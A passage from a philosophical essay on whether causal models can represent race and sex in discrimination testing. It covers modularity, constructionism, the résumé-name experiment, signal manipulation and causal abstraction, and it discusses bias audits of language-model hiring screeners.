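They conclude that these models rest on a mistake about what sex is, because the groups that matter for discrimination are social statuses. They support this with examples about Catholicism, mathematics and earlobes.

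### Catholicism

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin with religion because few people think of it as a bodily trait. A modeller might draw a box labelled "Catholic" and connect it with arrows to boxes for belief in the resurrection, belief in papal infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think arrows in either direction would be wrong, because these beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is.

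Suppose the modeller replaces Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue. By modularity, everything else about Catholicism should stay the same. That is believable for one person, since Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's imaginary Clara is Catholic even though she rejects Pope Francis and has not been to Mass since she was six. But if all Catholics made the change, Catholicism would no longer be the religion we know.

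The example shows that practices can constitute a status, and that it is a mistake to draw them as its causes or effects. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that "Why is John Catholic?" can have a causal answer, for instance that his parents raised him in the Church. An employer might also reject John because he is Catholic. So a status of this kind can have causes and effects other than the practices that constitute it.

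### Mathematics

The second example is meant to show that sex is like Catholicism in this respect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann write that "Math is a male-y thing", meaning that more men than women apply to study it and that decision makers associate it with men. They regard such facts as part of what sex means in our society. In their view, if women and men applied in equal numbers, both choosing mathematics and being a woman or a man would mean something different.

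The same facts also fit the theory that sex is anatomy and that parents and teachers steer girls away from mathematics. If that theory is right, the difference in applications is an effect of sex, and the arrow from S to D is correct. We cannot tell from data on who applies which theory is right, since both predict the same pattern. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that a full defence of constructionism is beyond the scope of their paper, so their support for the third premise comes mainly from the remaining example.

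### Attached earlobes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects applicants whose earlobes attach directly to the side of the head, because a boy who bullied her as a child had earlobes like that. Rejecting them is irrational and unkind, and it may breach her duty to judge applicants on their academic merits. But it isn't wrong in the way that sex discrimination is, because attached earlobes have no social meaning.

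If people with attached earlobes came to be seen as suited to the humanities and not to mathematics, there would be a reason to protect them from discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that being in the group would then partly mean being treated this way. They infer that if sex were only a shared trait, rejecting women would be no more troubling than rejecting people with attached earlobes is now.

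Like Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's example of left-handed applicants, the earlobe example shows that the special wrong of discrimination depends on social facts. It doesn't show that those facts are part of group membership, because the same people have attached earlobes before and after the change in attitudes. Similarly, an allergy can make it wrong to serve someone peanuts without being part of what a peanut is.

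The example therefore concerns what makes a fairness definition worth enforcing, not what the sex column has to record.

### The "Eddie Murphy" article

The argument about modularity grew out of an earlier one about discrimination law. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes around New York as "Mr. White". A shop gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without asking for collateral or identification. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, uses the sketch to illustrate the common view that someone suffers discrimination if an otherwise identical person of another race would have fared better.

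Courts have used similar language. In the first part of an essay for Phenomenal World (2019), Hu notes that Judea Pearl cites a US employment case, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, to support his causal account of discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same".

Kohler-Hausmann objects that there is no such otherwise identical person. Race affects people's medical care before birth, where they live and which schools they attend. We could change a person's race and keep all of this the same only if race were a sign, such as skin colour, with no more social meaning than freckles. She compares trying to isolate the effect of race to asking how being Germany instead of Uruguay affects some national statistic. If we set aside each country's history, language and institutions, there is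 no "Germanness" left whose effect we could measure.

The comparison may support a more modest conclusion, that researchers have reason to ask about more specific changes. An economist cannot estimate the effect of being Germany, because that covers too many differences at once, but can try to estimate the effect of joining a currency union. This difficulty doesn't show that countries must be simple before anyone can make causal claims about them.

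Kohler-Hausmann also argues that "discrimination" is a thick ethical concept, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for a concept that both describes and evaluates, like "brutality" or "coward". On her definition, an action is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Applying this definition requires knowing what the category consists of and what fair treatment would be, and measuring a causal effect cannot establish either.

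### Hu's defence of thick constructionism

*What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* (Hu, 2024) applies this approach to machine learning. Suppose a bank's system uses postcodes, which are correlated with race, but not race itself. Many researchers would try to determine whether the system decides on the basis of race by separating the different causal effects of race. When Hu presented the argument in 2022, she said that such approaches fail because of their "metaphysical timidity", and that a constructionist theory of race solves the puzzle.

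On a thick account, if living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of what it is to be Black in a certain city, a bank that decides by neighbourhood is deciding partly by race, and there is no need to trace an effect from race to neighbourhood. But the account needs a limit, because if everything correlated with race were part of race, any system that used income or education would be deciding by race. The original puzzle therefore remains, now as the question of which correlated factors are part of race.

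Hu's position also differs from the claim about modularity. A person can accept thick constructionism and still think that a causal model is useful for some questions about race, or reject it and still think that a particular model is badly drawn.

### Causes that nobody can manipulate

Long before this debate, the statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland raised a different objection with the slogan "no causation without manipulation." In their widely used framework for causal inference, a cause has to be something one could, at least hypothetically, do to a person. Holland argued that an attribute such as race fails this test, because a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. On this view, statements about the effects of race describe only correlations.

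Others think this is too strict. Pearl, the economist James Heckman, and Clark and Madelyn Glymour hold that a variable can be a cause even if practical obstacles prevent anyone from changing it (summarised in Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*). Heckman distinguishes the problem of defining an effect from the problem of measuring it. For example, nobody can move the Moon, but moving it would clearly change the tides.

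This is a good reply to anyone who thinks race cannot be a cause because nobody can change a person's race before a job interview. But Kohler-Hausmann accepts it and says her objection is theoretical, not practical. The real disagreement is closer to a dispute over an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who described a carburettor whose equations are so interconnected that no one could change one of them alone. Pearl replied that a modeller can simply suppose the change, without any physical means of making it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that a social status may become something else when we suppose such a change, just as a water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom becomes a hydroxide ion, which has different causal properties.

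*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) argues that what matters is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties, not whether someone of a different race would still be the same person. If every property of a person changed whenever their group did, it would make no sense to ask what the group caused. In less extreme cases, race may be separable from some variables but not others. For example, an applicant's race may be inseparable from the neighbourhood she grew up in but separable from an employer's decision to interview her.

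Weinberger adds that the usual problem is too many possible interventions rather than too few. A modeller could imagine changing a person's appearance, how others see them, or the racial inequalities in their society. He also discusses Alexandre Marcellesi's thought experiment in which someone changes a foetus's genes so that the child is born with a different race, understood biologically. Even if this made sense, it would be the wrong intervention for a candidate who wants to know why an employer rejected her last week, because someone who had lived that other life might never have applied.

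### Does elimination leave only biology?

Kasirzadeh and Smart use a process of elimination to reach a conclusion close to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's. They describe three positions on race and ask which fits the question of what a system would have predicted if a person's race had been different.

They rule out scepticism because it denies that races exist. They rule out constructionism because, as they describe it, constructionists keep the concept of race for the purpose of fighting injustice. On this view, race has a "purpose-relative reality" and arguably cannot vary apart from that purpose. This leaves the view that races are biological as "perhaps" the one viable theory, though they reject it as scientifically outdated.

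Each step can be questioned. A historian who does not believe in witches can still ask what would have happened to a woman if her neighbours had not thought she was one. Similarly, someone who doubts that races exist can ask what would have happened to an applicant with a different racial identity or a different racial label. The modeller would have to rename the variable but could keep the equations.

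A category's purpose also doesn't prevent us from imagining someone outside it. "Refugee" is a legal category that exists to protect people, and we can still ask whether a landlord would have accepted a family if they had not been refugees. Kasirzadeh and Smart themselves say that the events that shaped social categories could have been very different. If so, it should be easier to imagine a constructed category being different than a biological one.

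Their review, which they call representative, not exhaustive, also leaves out thin constructionism. They also treat biological theories as essentialist, although Michael Hardimon's minimalist races and Quayshawn Spencer's continental populations have no essences. Constructionists disagree about whether race requires hierarchy, so an argument against Haslanger's version may not apply to Chike Jeffers's.

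Even if the eliminations worked, they would leave a biological view of race, which need not be essentialist. Kasirzadeh and Smart also advise modellers to state which theory of race they have adopted and why. This advice does not depend on the elimination argument, so the argument's failure does not undermine it.

### Putting society in the equations

Thin constructionism offers a consistent way to read a causal model. Consider the earlier equation for a test score, T = 70 − 6A + U, and suppose that A records a person's ancestry and appearance. The coefficient −6 is then the effect of how society treats people with that ancestry and appearance, for example by giving them worse schools. In a society without racism, the coefficient might be 0, but A would still record ancestry and appearance. Changing A means supposing that an applicant had a different ancestry and appearance in our actual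 society.

On this reading, the model includes the social facts in the equations that connect A with other variables, not in A itself. The reading is not essentialist because it does not require ancestry to explain low scores except through the way people respond to it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could reply that this concedes their main point, because membership still consists in having an inherent trait. That is true of thin constructionism, but the calculation works equally well with a variable that isn't an inherent trait.

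A social status can fit a causal model if the modeller doesn't count its constituents among its effects. Citizenship, for example, exists only through law and government, and the right to live in the country is part of what it is. An arrow from citizenship to that right would be the kind of mistake that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe, but an arrow to wages would not, because earning a certain wage is not part of being a citizen. An economist can try to estimate how much a person's wage would rise if the government made her a citizen, without treating citizenship as a bodily trait. So the last step of the argument does not follow from the others.

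### One applicant or every applicant

Kohler-Hausmann describes an imaginary society of Royals and Non-Royals, in which Royals wear purple capes and Non-Royals must step off the pavement to let them pass. She argues that a Non-Royal steps into the road because the other person is a Royal, which is a matter of social standing, and not because of the cape. Weinberger discusses the example in his reply to her.

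The general practice of stepping aside for Royals is probably part of what makes them royal. But they would still be Royals if one particular pedestrian refused to step aside, so her stepping aside is not part of their royal status and can be an effect of meeting a Royal.

The same distinction applies to mathematics. If one woman in the earlier example switches to mathematics, the subject stays male-dominated and her chance of admission is about 40%. If 400 women switch, 600 women and 600 men will apply. At the old rates the department would admit 240 women and 300 men, a total of 540, up from 380, so the rates have to fall unless it adds places. The committee might also stop thinking of mathematics as a subject for men, and the 10-point gap might shrink.

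Either way, changing how people choose departments also changes how the department admits them, so modularity fails. But a shortage of places has nothing to do with what sex is. A modeller could represent both changes by adding a variable for the number of women who apply. When modularity fails for a whole population, the cause may be constitution or something the modeller left out.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recognize the difference between changing one person and changing a category, but reply that we study John and Clara only to learn about general relations in society, and that causal diagrams are supposed to show what would happen under an intervention. This is a serious objection to asking what Berkeley's admission rate would have been if women had chosen departments as men did, because that would involve changing the behaviour of thousands of people.

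The objection is weaker against counterfactual fairness, which changes one applicant's group and leaves society as it is. But thick accounts can still pose a problem. If housing is part of race, as on Paul Taylor's account, a model that represents housing as an effect of race is wrong even about a single applicant.

### Do path-specific methods already represent social construction?

Someone might answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann with path-specific fairness, in which the modeller removes only the effects of race that follow unfair causal paths. A model that measures only the direct effect may make race look like no more than a name on an application form. A path-specific model can also represent how a school hostile to Black students lowers their grades, or how race affects a family's wealth and, through it, a person's work history. Hu presents this argument in *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal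 World, 2019) before answering it.

She calls path-specific methods a significant advance but does not think they fully meet Kohler-Hausmann's challenge. The diagram still has a race variable at the top, and the modeller changes its value and traces the effects downwards. Her assessment seems right. The arrows can show that society attaches consequences to race, as thin constructionists believe, but they cannot show that attending a hostile school is part of what race is, because an arrow stands for a causal relation. A modeller who wants to show this needs a different kind of diagram.

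In practice the two views may lead to the same system. A company that considers the route through neighbourhood unfair will remove its influence, and a thick constructionist who objects to decisions based on neighbourhood will want the same. People who hold the two views are more likely to disagree when someone calls a route fair. If choosing certain subjects is part of what sex is, a university that admits people partly by subject is acting on sex and has to defend doing so. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such a defence could succeed, since they do not think every practice that acts on sex is wrong.

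Hu also doubts that the causal reasoning adds anything. She argues that we will say we chose the right routes if a method produces outcomes we already consider fair, and change our minds about the routes if it doesn't. She concludes that our judgements about outcomes determine the diagram, not the other way round.

This may happen, but it doesn't have to. Before seeing any results, a company might decide that applicants should not lose out because a previous employer underpaid them. A causal model could then show that past pay accounts for most of the gap in the company's interview rates, which the company may not have expected. The company might then change its view of those rates and keep its view about past pay.

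### Separable, inherent or essential

The argument from modularity establishes a requirement of separability. If a modeller draws an arrow from A to another variable, that variable must not be part of what A is. A data table cannot show whether a model meets this requirement, so someone has to say what A consists of.

An inherent trait meets the requirement easily, because ancestry and anatomy are distinct from almost every social fact in a model. A social status can meet it too, but less easily as the model grows. A diagram with a single arrow from race to an interview decision is compatible with nearly any theory of race. If the modeller adds arrows from race to housing, schooling, employment and how other people treat a person, these become effects of race, so race cannot consist of any of them. If the model treats every relevant social fact as an effect, A can represent little other than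 ancestry and appearance.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's conclusion is therefore right about some models but not all. It is most nearly right about counterfactual fairness as people usually apply it to race, because that definition requires the modeller to follow every effect of race on the system's inputs. Thick constructionists have good reason to object to such a model, though thin constructionists can accept it.

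A causal model of race or sex does not imply essentialism, the view that the trait by its own nature explains the other characteristics of the people who have it. An arrow from race to test scores, for example, may represent the effect of underfunded schools.

In their 2024 article, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that any empirical test of discrimination needs a sociological theory of what race is and a normative theory of what treatment is fair, given what race is. They say they are not arguing that such tests are impossible or misguided. This claim is weaker than the one in their earlier paper, and their argument supports it much better. The claim leaves open which theory of race a test should use.

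## Can a test use perceived race, or signs of race, instead of race itself?

In most tests for discrimination, the tester changes a sign of race, such as a name, rather than race itself, and records how the decision maker responds. If such tests work, a company might be able to check its hiring system for racial bias without first settling what race is.

### Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* In 2001 and 2002, they answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with invented résumés. They sent four résumés to most advertisers, two stronger and two weaker. Of the two résumés at each quality level, they randomly gave one a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh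 or Greg Baker.

Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, about 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names, which received them 6.45% of the time. An extra year of experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 percentage points, so a white-sounding name had about the same effect as eight more years of experience. Because the names were assigned to résumés at random, differences in the applicants' qualifications cannot explain the gap.

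Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment varied names that had to match both the race of the people who have them and the race that strangers would guess. They first looked for names that were much more common among babies of one race in Massachusetts birth records. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names in the records, because many people did not recognise them as such.

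In a footnote, Bertrand and Mullainathan say that their results are technically about the "racial soundingness of names". Many Black Americans don't have distinctive names, and some employers may not have noticed the names.

The names may also have suggested social class. Among Black girls born in Massachusetts, 70% had mothers who had finished high school, but the average for the Black women's names in the experiment was 61%. For white girls and the white women's names, the figures were 84% and 92%. The racial gap in mothers' education was therefore 31 points for the names in the experiment, compared with 14 points for girls born in the state.

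Bertrand and Mullainathan doubt that class explains the result. Within each group, names linked to better-educated mothers did not get more callbacks. Résumés with the name Aisha had a callback rate of 2.2%, and those with the name Latonya 9.1%, although 77% of Aishas' mothers had finished high school, compared with 31% of Latonyas' mothers. Each woman's name appeared on about 200 résumés, so such differences could be due to chance. The check also uses the real backgrounds of people with each name, which employers may not know. An employer who associates every Black-sounding name with poverty would treat Aisha and Latonya alike.

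### What the employer believed

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose studying the effects of perceived race instead of actual race, because an experimenter can change what an employer believes about an applicant's race but can't change the race itself.

The proposal also helps researchers avoid post-treatment bias. If they treat race as a trait from birth and compare only applicants with equal experience, they may remove part of the effect of race. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner suggests treating the cause as starting when the decision maker first perceives the person's race, so that researchers can hold earlier experience constant.

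Testing with perceived race, or signs of race, requires no theory of what makes someone Black, only the assumption that employers classify people by race. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that researchers still need to know what people associate with race. They imagine an anthropologist who studies how people react to someone they take to be a witch. Unless she knows what these people associate with witches, she can't tell whether a pointed hat is the right cue or what belief it produces.

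Weinberger objects that the proposal requires details that often don't matter. The résumé experiment is informative even if we don't know how many people read each résumé or when they noticed the name. He also points out that perceived race cannot simply replace race in a causal model. If earlier discrimination kept an applicant from gaining qualifications, and a new employer also reacts to her race, the new employer's perception may explain that reaction but cannot explain why she has fewer qualifications. A test that defines A as the race a recruiter perceives therefore misses the effects of earlier bias, which counterfactual fairness would count.

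### A bundle of sticks

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, keep race in the model but divide it into elements. They recommend two kinds of study. One exposes people to a racial cue, as the résumé experiment did. The other compares members of the same racial group who differ in some element that could be changed.

In their lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) say that the best elements for causal research are part of race, closely correlated with it and open to change. Surnames vary in how closely they correlate with race. About 90% of Americans with the surname Washington are Black, compared with 75% of those with the surname Jefferson. The most useful element may also depend on the country. The slides quote research finding that skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnoracial categories do in Haiti, where most people identify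 as Black, while the categories explain more in Guatemala.

This proposal suits a thick constructionist, who can count neighbourhood or schooling among the elements. But it doesn't say what makes something an element of race, or how the elements combine to make up race. Weinberger argues that it therefore cannot explain why the experimenters chose the names they did. In their data, the callback rate was 7.8% for Greg and 15.9% for Brad. Nobody would call that difference an effect of race, even if it were not due to chance. Yet changing Greg to Brad changes the applicant's name just as changing Greg to Jamal does. The change to Jamal matters because it gives the employer different information about the applicant's race.

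### Names as signals

Weinberger's own proposal starts from this point. Let C be the category, such as race, S a signal of it, such as a name, and Y the employer's response:

C → S → Y

An ordinary intervention on the name (S) cuts the arrow from race (C), so the name no longer carries information about race. Weinberger describes an alternative, a signal manipulation, in which the experimenter gives S the value it would have had if C had been different. A Black applicant called Jamal might have been called Greg if he had been white, so the experimenter changes Jamal to Greg. Any change in the employer's response is then an effect of race that passes through the name.

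The same idea covers studies in which nobody changes a signal. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A larger disparity by day would be evidence that officers use race to decide whom to stop. Darkness blocks the signal of a driver's race without making the driver look like a member of another race.

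Such a test can work only if race is different from the signals an experimenter changes. Weinberger thinks a socially constructed category can meet this condition, and compares race to the authenticity of a painting. A dealer cannot turn a forgery into an original, but can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The price depends on social conventions, but being authentic is still different from being labeled authentic.

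The comparison may suit thin constructionism better than thick. A painting is authentic because of who painted it, and society determines only how much that authenticity is worth. His discussion of Kohler-Hausmann's Royals is more useful here, because a Non-Royal who puts on a purple cape does not become a Royal. An experimenter could therefore use a cape to test how people treat Royals without assuming that royalty is an inherent trait.

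Mossé and colleagues reply that the proposal has to treat every trait that might be part of race, including names, universities and subordination, as a signal of race. The proposal would then avoid the thick constructionist's problem only by adopting thin constructionism.

They make the same objection to a model by VanderWeele and Robinson, which they consider very similar to Weinberger's. In *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2013) discuss a strong reading of "the effect of race" as the joint effect of skin colour, parents' skin colour, genetic background and cultural context. They say this reading requires us to think of all four as changeable and faces several difficulties. The four could be signals of race, as Mossé and colleagues suggest, but changing them together also resembles changing several sticks in Sen and Wasow's bundle.

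Mossé and colleagues' objection is weaker against a single experiment than against a model that includes many social facts, because an experimenter who uses names to signal race has to deny only that the name on the page is part of the applicant's race. A thick constructionist who thinks names are also part of race would still object.

### The same record, read differently

A different problem arises if perceiving a person's race changes how a decision maker understands everything else about that person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to bring charges. Let D be the race that the prosecutor perceives, b or w, and let X be the rest of the file. Researchers usually want to estimate the average of

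Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)

where Y is the charging decision. The formula seems to compare two people who are alike except for race. But suppose that both files show no earlier arrests. If the prosecutor knows that Black people are more likely to be arrested during their lives, the Black person's clean record is surprising and the white person's is not. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore replace X with a term, DX, that stands for the record as belonging to a person of a certain perceived race.

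Psychological research suggests that perceived race can affect how people interpret other traits, and that those traits can affect perceived race. In one study, people were more likely to see a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black. In another, people were more likely to classify someone as white if the person wore high-status clothes.

But the new notation does not change the number an experiment produces. The usual formula already allows a clean record to have a different effect for each perceived race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found such a pattern with ordinary methods. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones, and the second increase was small enough to be due to chance.

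Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument matters more for how researchers interpret the result. If believing that someone is poor is part of perceiving them as Black, a researcher who adds proof that both applicants are middle-class removes part of the effect of perceived race. The researcher may have a good reason to do so, but it has to come from a view about which beliefs an employer may fairly act on.

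Another of their examples is arrest location. If both files say that the arrest took place in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn, the prosecutor may find the location expected for the Black person and unexpected for the white one, so the files differ in how unusual the arrest seems even though the location is the same. Differences in charging might also favour Black people. A prosecutor who thinks that police arrest Black people too readily might give less weight to a Black person's past arrests, and so charge white people with identical records more often. Whether that is discrimination depends on how prosecutors ought to treat such records, which we can't determine from charging rates.

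### Can a signal be isolated?

Mossé and colleagues argue that Greiner and Rubin's proposal moves the modularity problem from race to perceived race without solving it. If names and education are part of what race is, then perceiving someone's race involves perceiving their name and education, so an experimenter could not change the perception of race without changing the others.

Weinberger replies to such worries that one signal of race is sometimes isolated from the others. In the résumé experiment, the employer could not see the applicant and the experimenters assigned addresses at random, so the name could change while every other racial signal stayed the same. If the résumé had also named a historically Black university, employers might still have thought that "Greg" was Black, and the test would have failed.

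Mossé and colleagues consider this too optimistic, because a name can also change how an employer reads the applicant's university, home town and work experience. That is a good reason not to treat "perceived race" and "perceived education" as separate variables. But the experimenter changes only the name on the page. If the employer then reads the unchanged line about the university differently, that is one of the ways the name affects the decision. A model whose variables are the written name, the written university and the callback can still be modular.

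Weinberger accepts that some signals cannot be isolated. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man copied Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman copied Donald Trump's. Many people in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the original, partly because he smiled so much. This does not necessarily show that Clinton faced no bias against women, because people read a man's smile differently from a woman's. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, but once the experimenter starts adjusting gestures, it is hard to say where to stop. Weinberger thinks that, in such cases, the question of how the audience would have treated a male Clinton no longer has a clear causal meaning.

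A job interview is closer to the debate than to the résumé experiment. If an employer rejects a Black candidate for telling an "inappropriate" joke, the candidate's race may have affected whether the joke seemed inappropriate. Weinberger still wants to keep causal tests where they make sense. Employers are generally allowed to reject people they dislike, so a law against racial discrimination has to distinguish rejection because of race from rejection because of dislike. If changing a person's race meant changing everything about them, nobody could draw that distinction.

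### When the employer is wrong

Suppose an employer rejects a white applicant called Jamal because she thinks he is Black. If perceived race is the cause that matters, this is racial discrimination. Weinberger describes a different view, that a person suffers racial discrimination only if the perception is accurate. He admits this may be controversial, but argues that research and law are mainly concerned with people whose race others perceive correctly. Mossé and colleagues also doubt that acting on a mistaken perception should count as wrongful racial discrimination. They think a person's actual race at least affects how, and how seriously, the act is wrong.

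Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite the legal scholars Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes for the opposite view, that the wrong is acting on the harmful social meanings attached to race, so the victim's "true" race is irrelevant.

The two views can agree about the résumé experiment. Its applicants were fictitious, so they had no race for employers to get right or wrong. The results are evidence about real Black applicants because employers would probably respond to a real Jamal the same way. The views disagree about who could complain, so a company that investigates complaints needs to decide whether to accept one from the white Jamal. Its race column will not show that the employer took him to be Black.

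### Changing the cue for a language model

A company that uses a language model to screen applications can run similar tests by changing the applicant's name, the pronouns in a reference, the dialect of a cover letter or an explicit statement of race. It can also submit the same résumé under two names and compare the decisions, whereas a human employer would be suspicious of the duplicate.

Greiner and Rubin's approach is harder to apply to a language model, because it is unclear what would count as the moment when the model perceives race. Testing a signal of race requires only the input text and the model's answer. This fits what Leavitt (*Which Effect of Race?*, 2026) calls the exposure-based way of studying discrimination.

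The choice of cue can greatly affect a test's result. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in Standard American English without mentioning anyone's race. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. But the same models expressed more positive views when the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly. Those models are now several generations old, but testers can still make the mistake of trying only one cue.

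Suppose a company tests its model on 1,000 applications and gets these invented results:

| What the tester changes | Recommended with the white-associated version | Recommended with the Black-associated version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Name | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
| Dialect of the cover letter | 50% | 38% | 12 points |

If the company had changed only the stated race, it would have found no bias. The developer may have trained the model to give equal answers when a text states a person's race, but that training might not affect how the model responds to names or dialects.

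The cues may also differ in how strongly they indicate race. Suppose the model's recommendation rate falls in proportion to the share of a surname's holders who are Black, with a drop of 10 percentage points at 100%. Compared with a surname whose share is near zero, the gap would be about 9 points for Washington and 7.5 for Jefferson, even though the model applies the same rule to both.

A cue may also carry information about something other than race. Dialect, for example, can suggest region, schooling or formality. To check for this, the tester could add a cover letter in a low-prestige dialect spoken mostly by white people. If the model also recommends those applicants 12 points less often, it is probably responding to nonstandard English in general. Penalizing nonstandard English might still hurt Black applicants most, and comparing recommendation rates by race could reveal this.

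Weinberger says that different cues could in principle measure the same effect of race, as long as each accounts for the whole route by which race influences the decision. If the cues in the table still give different results after the tester adjusts for differences in their strength, at least one of them does not meet this condition. The company then has no basis for reporting any single row as "the effect of race".

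But the company can't use the disagreement to determine which theory of race is correct, because people with different theories can accept the same table. A thick constructionist might say that dialect is part of race and count all 12 points as an effect of race. Someone who thinks that race is ancestry could say that dialect is a separate trait that is more common among Black people and has its own effect. Sen and Wasow could report three effects, one for each of three elements.

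Pronouns raise similar questions about sex and gender. "She" usually indicates how a person wants others to refer to her, so a test that changes pronouns fits a definition based on gender identity better than one based on anatomy. The test also has to isolate the pronoun from other signs of gender. If a résumé mentions that the applicant captained a women's football team, changing "she" to "he" in the applicant's reference gives the model conflicting signals. A gap of zero between the two versions might then mean only that the model relied on the mention of the football team.

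## Can a formal model state what a social group consists of?

Whether a gap in hiring test results counts as an effect of race depends on what race includes. The arrows of an ordinary causal diagram cannot show this. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose a new kind of diagram to show it, while Mossé and colleagues link two ordinary causal models.

### Constitutive diagrams

At the end of *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree with Judea Pearl that researchers should set out how they think the world produces their data, but suggest including constitutive relations as well as causal ones. The nodes of a constitutive diagram would be social practices, beliefs, regularities and relations, and a link from a node to a category would mean that the node is part of what makes the category what it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to a model of a water molecule,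 in which the lines between the atoms show how the molecule is put together rather than the order of events.

The nodes for Catholicism would include Sunday Mass and the role of the Pope. The nodes for sex might include the pattern of who applies to study mathematics and the expectations of those who read the applications.

A causal diagram of the Berkeley admissions lets a researcher ask how many women the university would have admitted if they had chosen departments as men did. A constitutive diagram would instead let the researcher ask how the social meaning of being a woman would change if women and men chose the same departments. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the second question is closer to the purpose of anti-discrimination law, which they take to include changing what such categories mean.

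They do not draw a constitutive diagram of sex, however, or explain how to work out an answer from one. The links in such a diagram have no equations, unlike the arrows of a structural causal model. If the Church gave up the doctrine that the Pope is infallible, the diagram of Catholicism would not show whether the result was a changed Catholicism or a different religion. The Church made papal infallibility a dogma only in 1870, and few people would say there were no Catholics before then.

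Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that infallibility may not be constitutive. They leave open how to determine what is, and what moral theory to use in deciding which ways of acting on a category are wrong. A company could therefore use a constitutive diagram to record its theory of a group, but not yet to test a hiring system.

### Crimson and red

Mossé and colleagues use causal abstraction, a method developed outside research on discrimination for relating a detailed causal model to a simpler model of the same situation. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019) gives a series of increasingly strict definitions of causal abstraction, starting from one that Rubenstein and others published in 2017.

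Mossé and colleagues introduce the method with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. In the detailed model, the shade of an object affects whether the bird pecks, and the shade can be crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise. In the simple model, the colour affects whether the bird pecks, and the colour can be red or blue. An alignment, written τ (the Greek letter tau), translates the values of one model into those of the other:

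τ(crimson) = τ(scarlet) = red

τ(cyan) = τ(turquoise) = blue

An alignment alone guarantees very little, since a modeller can align any model with any other. The alignment must also be causally consistent. This means that the modeller gets the same result by changing the shade in the detailed model and then translating the outcome, or by translating the change first and then making it in the simple model. If I is an intervention in the detailed model, the condition is

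τ(outcomes in the detailed model after I) = outcomes in the simple model after τ(I)

Changing crimson to cyan stops the bird from pecking, and so does changing red to blue. The same holds for the other shades, so this alignment is consistent. The alignment would be inconsistent for a bird that pecked only at crimson, because making an object red would cause pecking if the object became crimson but not if it became scarlet.

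Perfect consistency is a strict requirement, so Mossé and colleagues also define an approximate version. It requires the distance between the two sets of outcomes to be less than a tolerance, ε, for every intervention. For a yes-or-no outcome, the distance can be the difference between two probabilities.

A single model with separate variables for colour and shade would violate modularity, because nobody can turn a crimson object blue while keeping it crimson. But that is no reason to deny that an object's red colour makes the bird peck.

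### A model of race on two levels

The same method can represent a thick constructionist theory of race. Suppose the detailed model has variables for a job applicant's ancestry, appearance, name and schooling, all of which may affect whether an employer calls the applicant back. The simple model has one arrow, from race to callback. The alignment specifies which combinations of the four features make a person Black and which make them white.

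If each of the four features has two values, one more typical of Black people and one more typical of white people, there are 16 combinations, and the alignment must assign a race to each. A crude rule might count a person as Black if at least three features have the value more typical of Black people. Five of the 16 combinations meet this condition.

Under this rule, a person's name is part of their race, but changing it does not always change their race. Someone with all four features remains Black after changing their name, while someone with exactly three, including the name, does not. The rule also specifies how the elements combine, which Sen and Wasow's "bundle of sticks" did not.

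However, the rule counts a person with Black ancestry and a Black appearance as white if their name and schooling are more typical of white people. Few people would accept this, and they can object to it because the modeller wrote the rule down. Someone who thinks race is ancestry could write a different alignment that ignores the other three features. As Mossé and colleagues point out, the framework does not imply that race or gender is socially constructed, and a modeller can use it with any theory of what constitutes them.

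Placing race and its constituents in separate models removes the conflict with modularity as follows:

1. The detailed model has variables for name and schooling but none for race. An applicant's name can change while her schooling stays the same, so this model can be modular.
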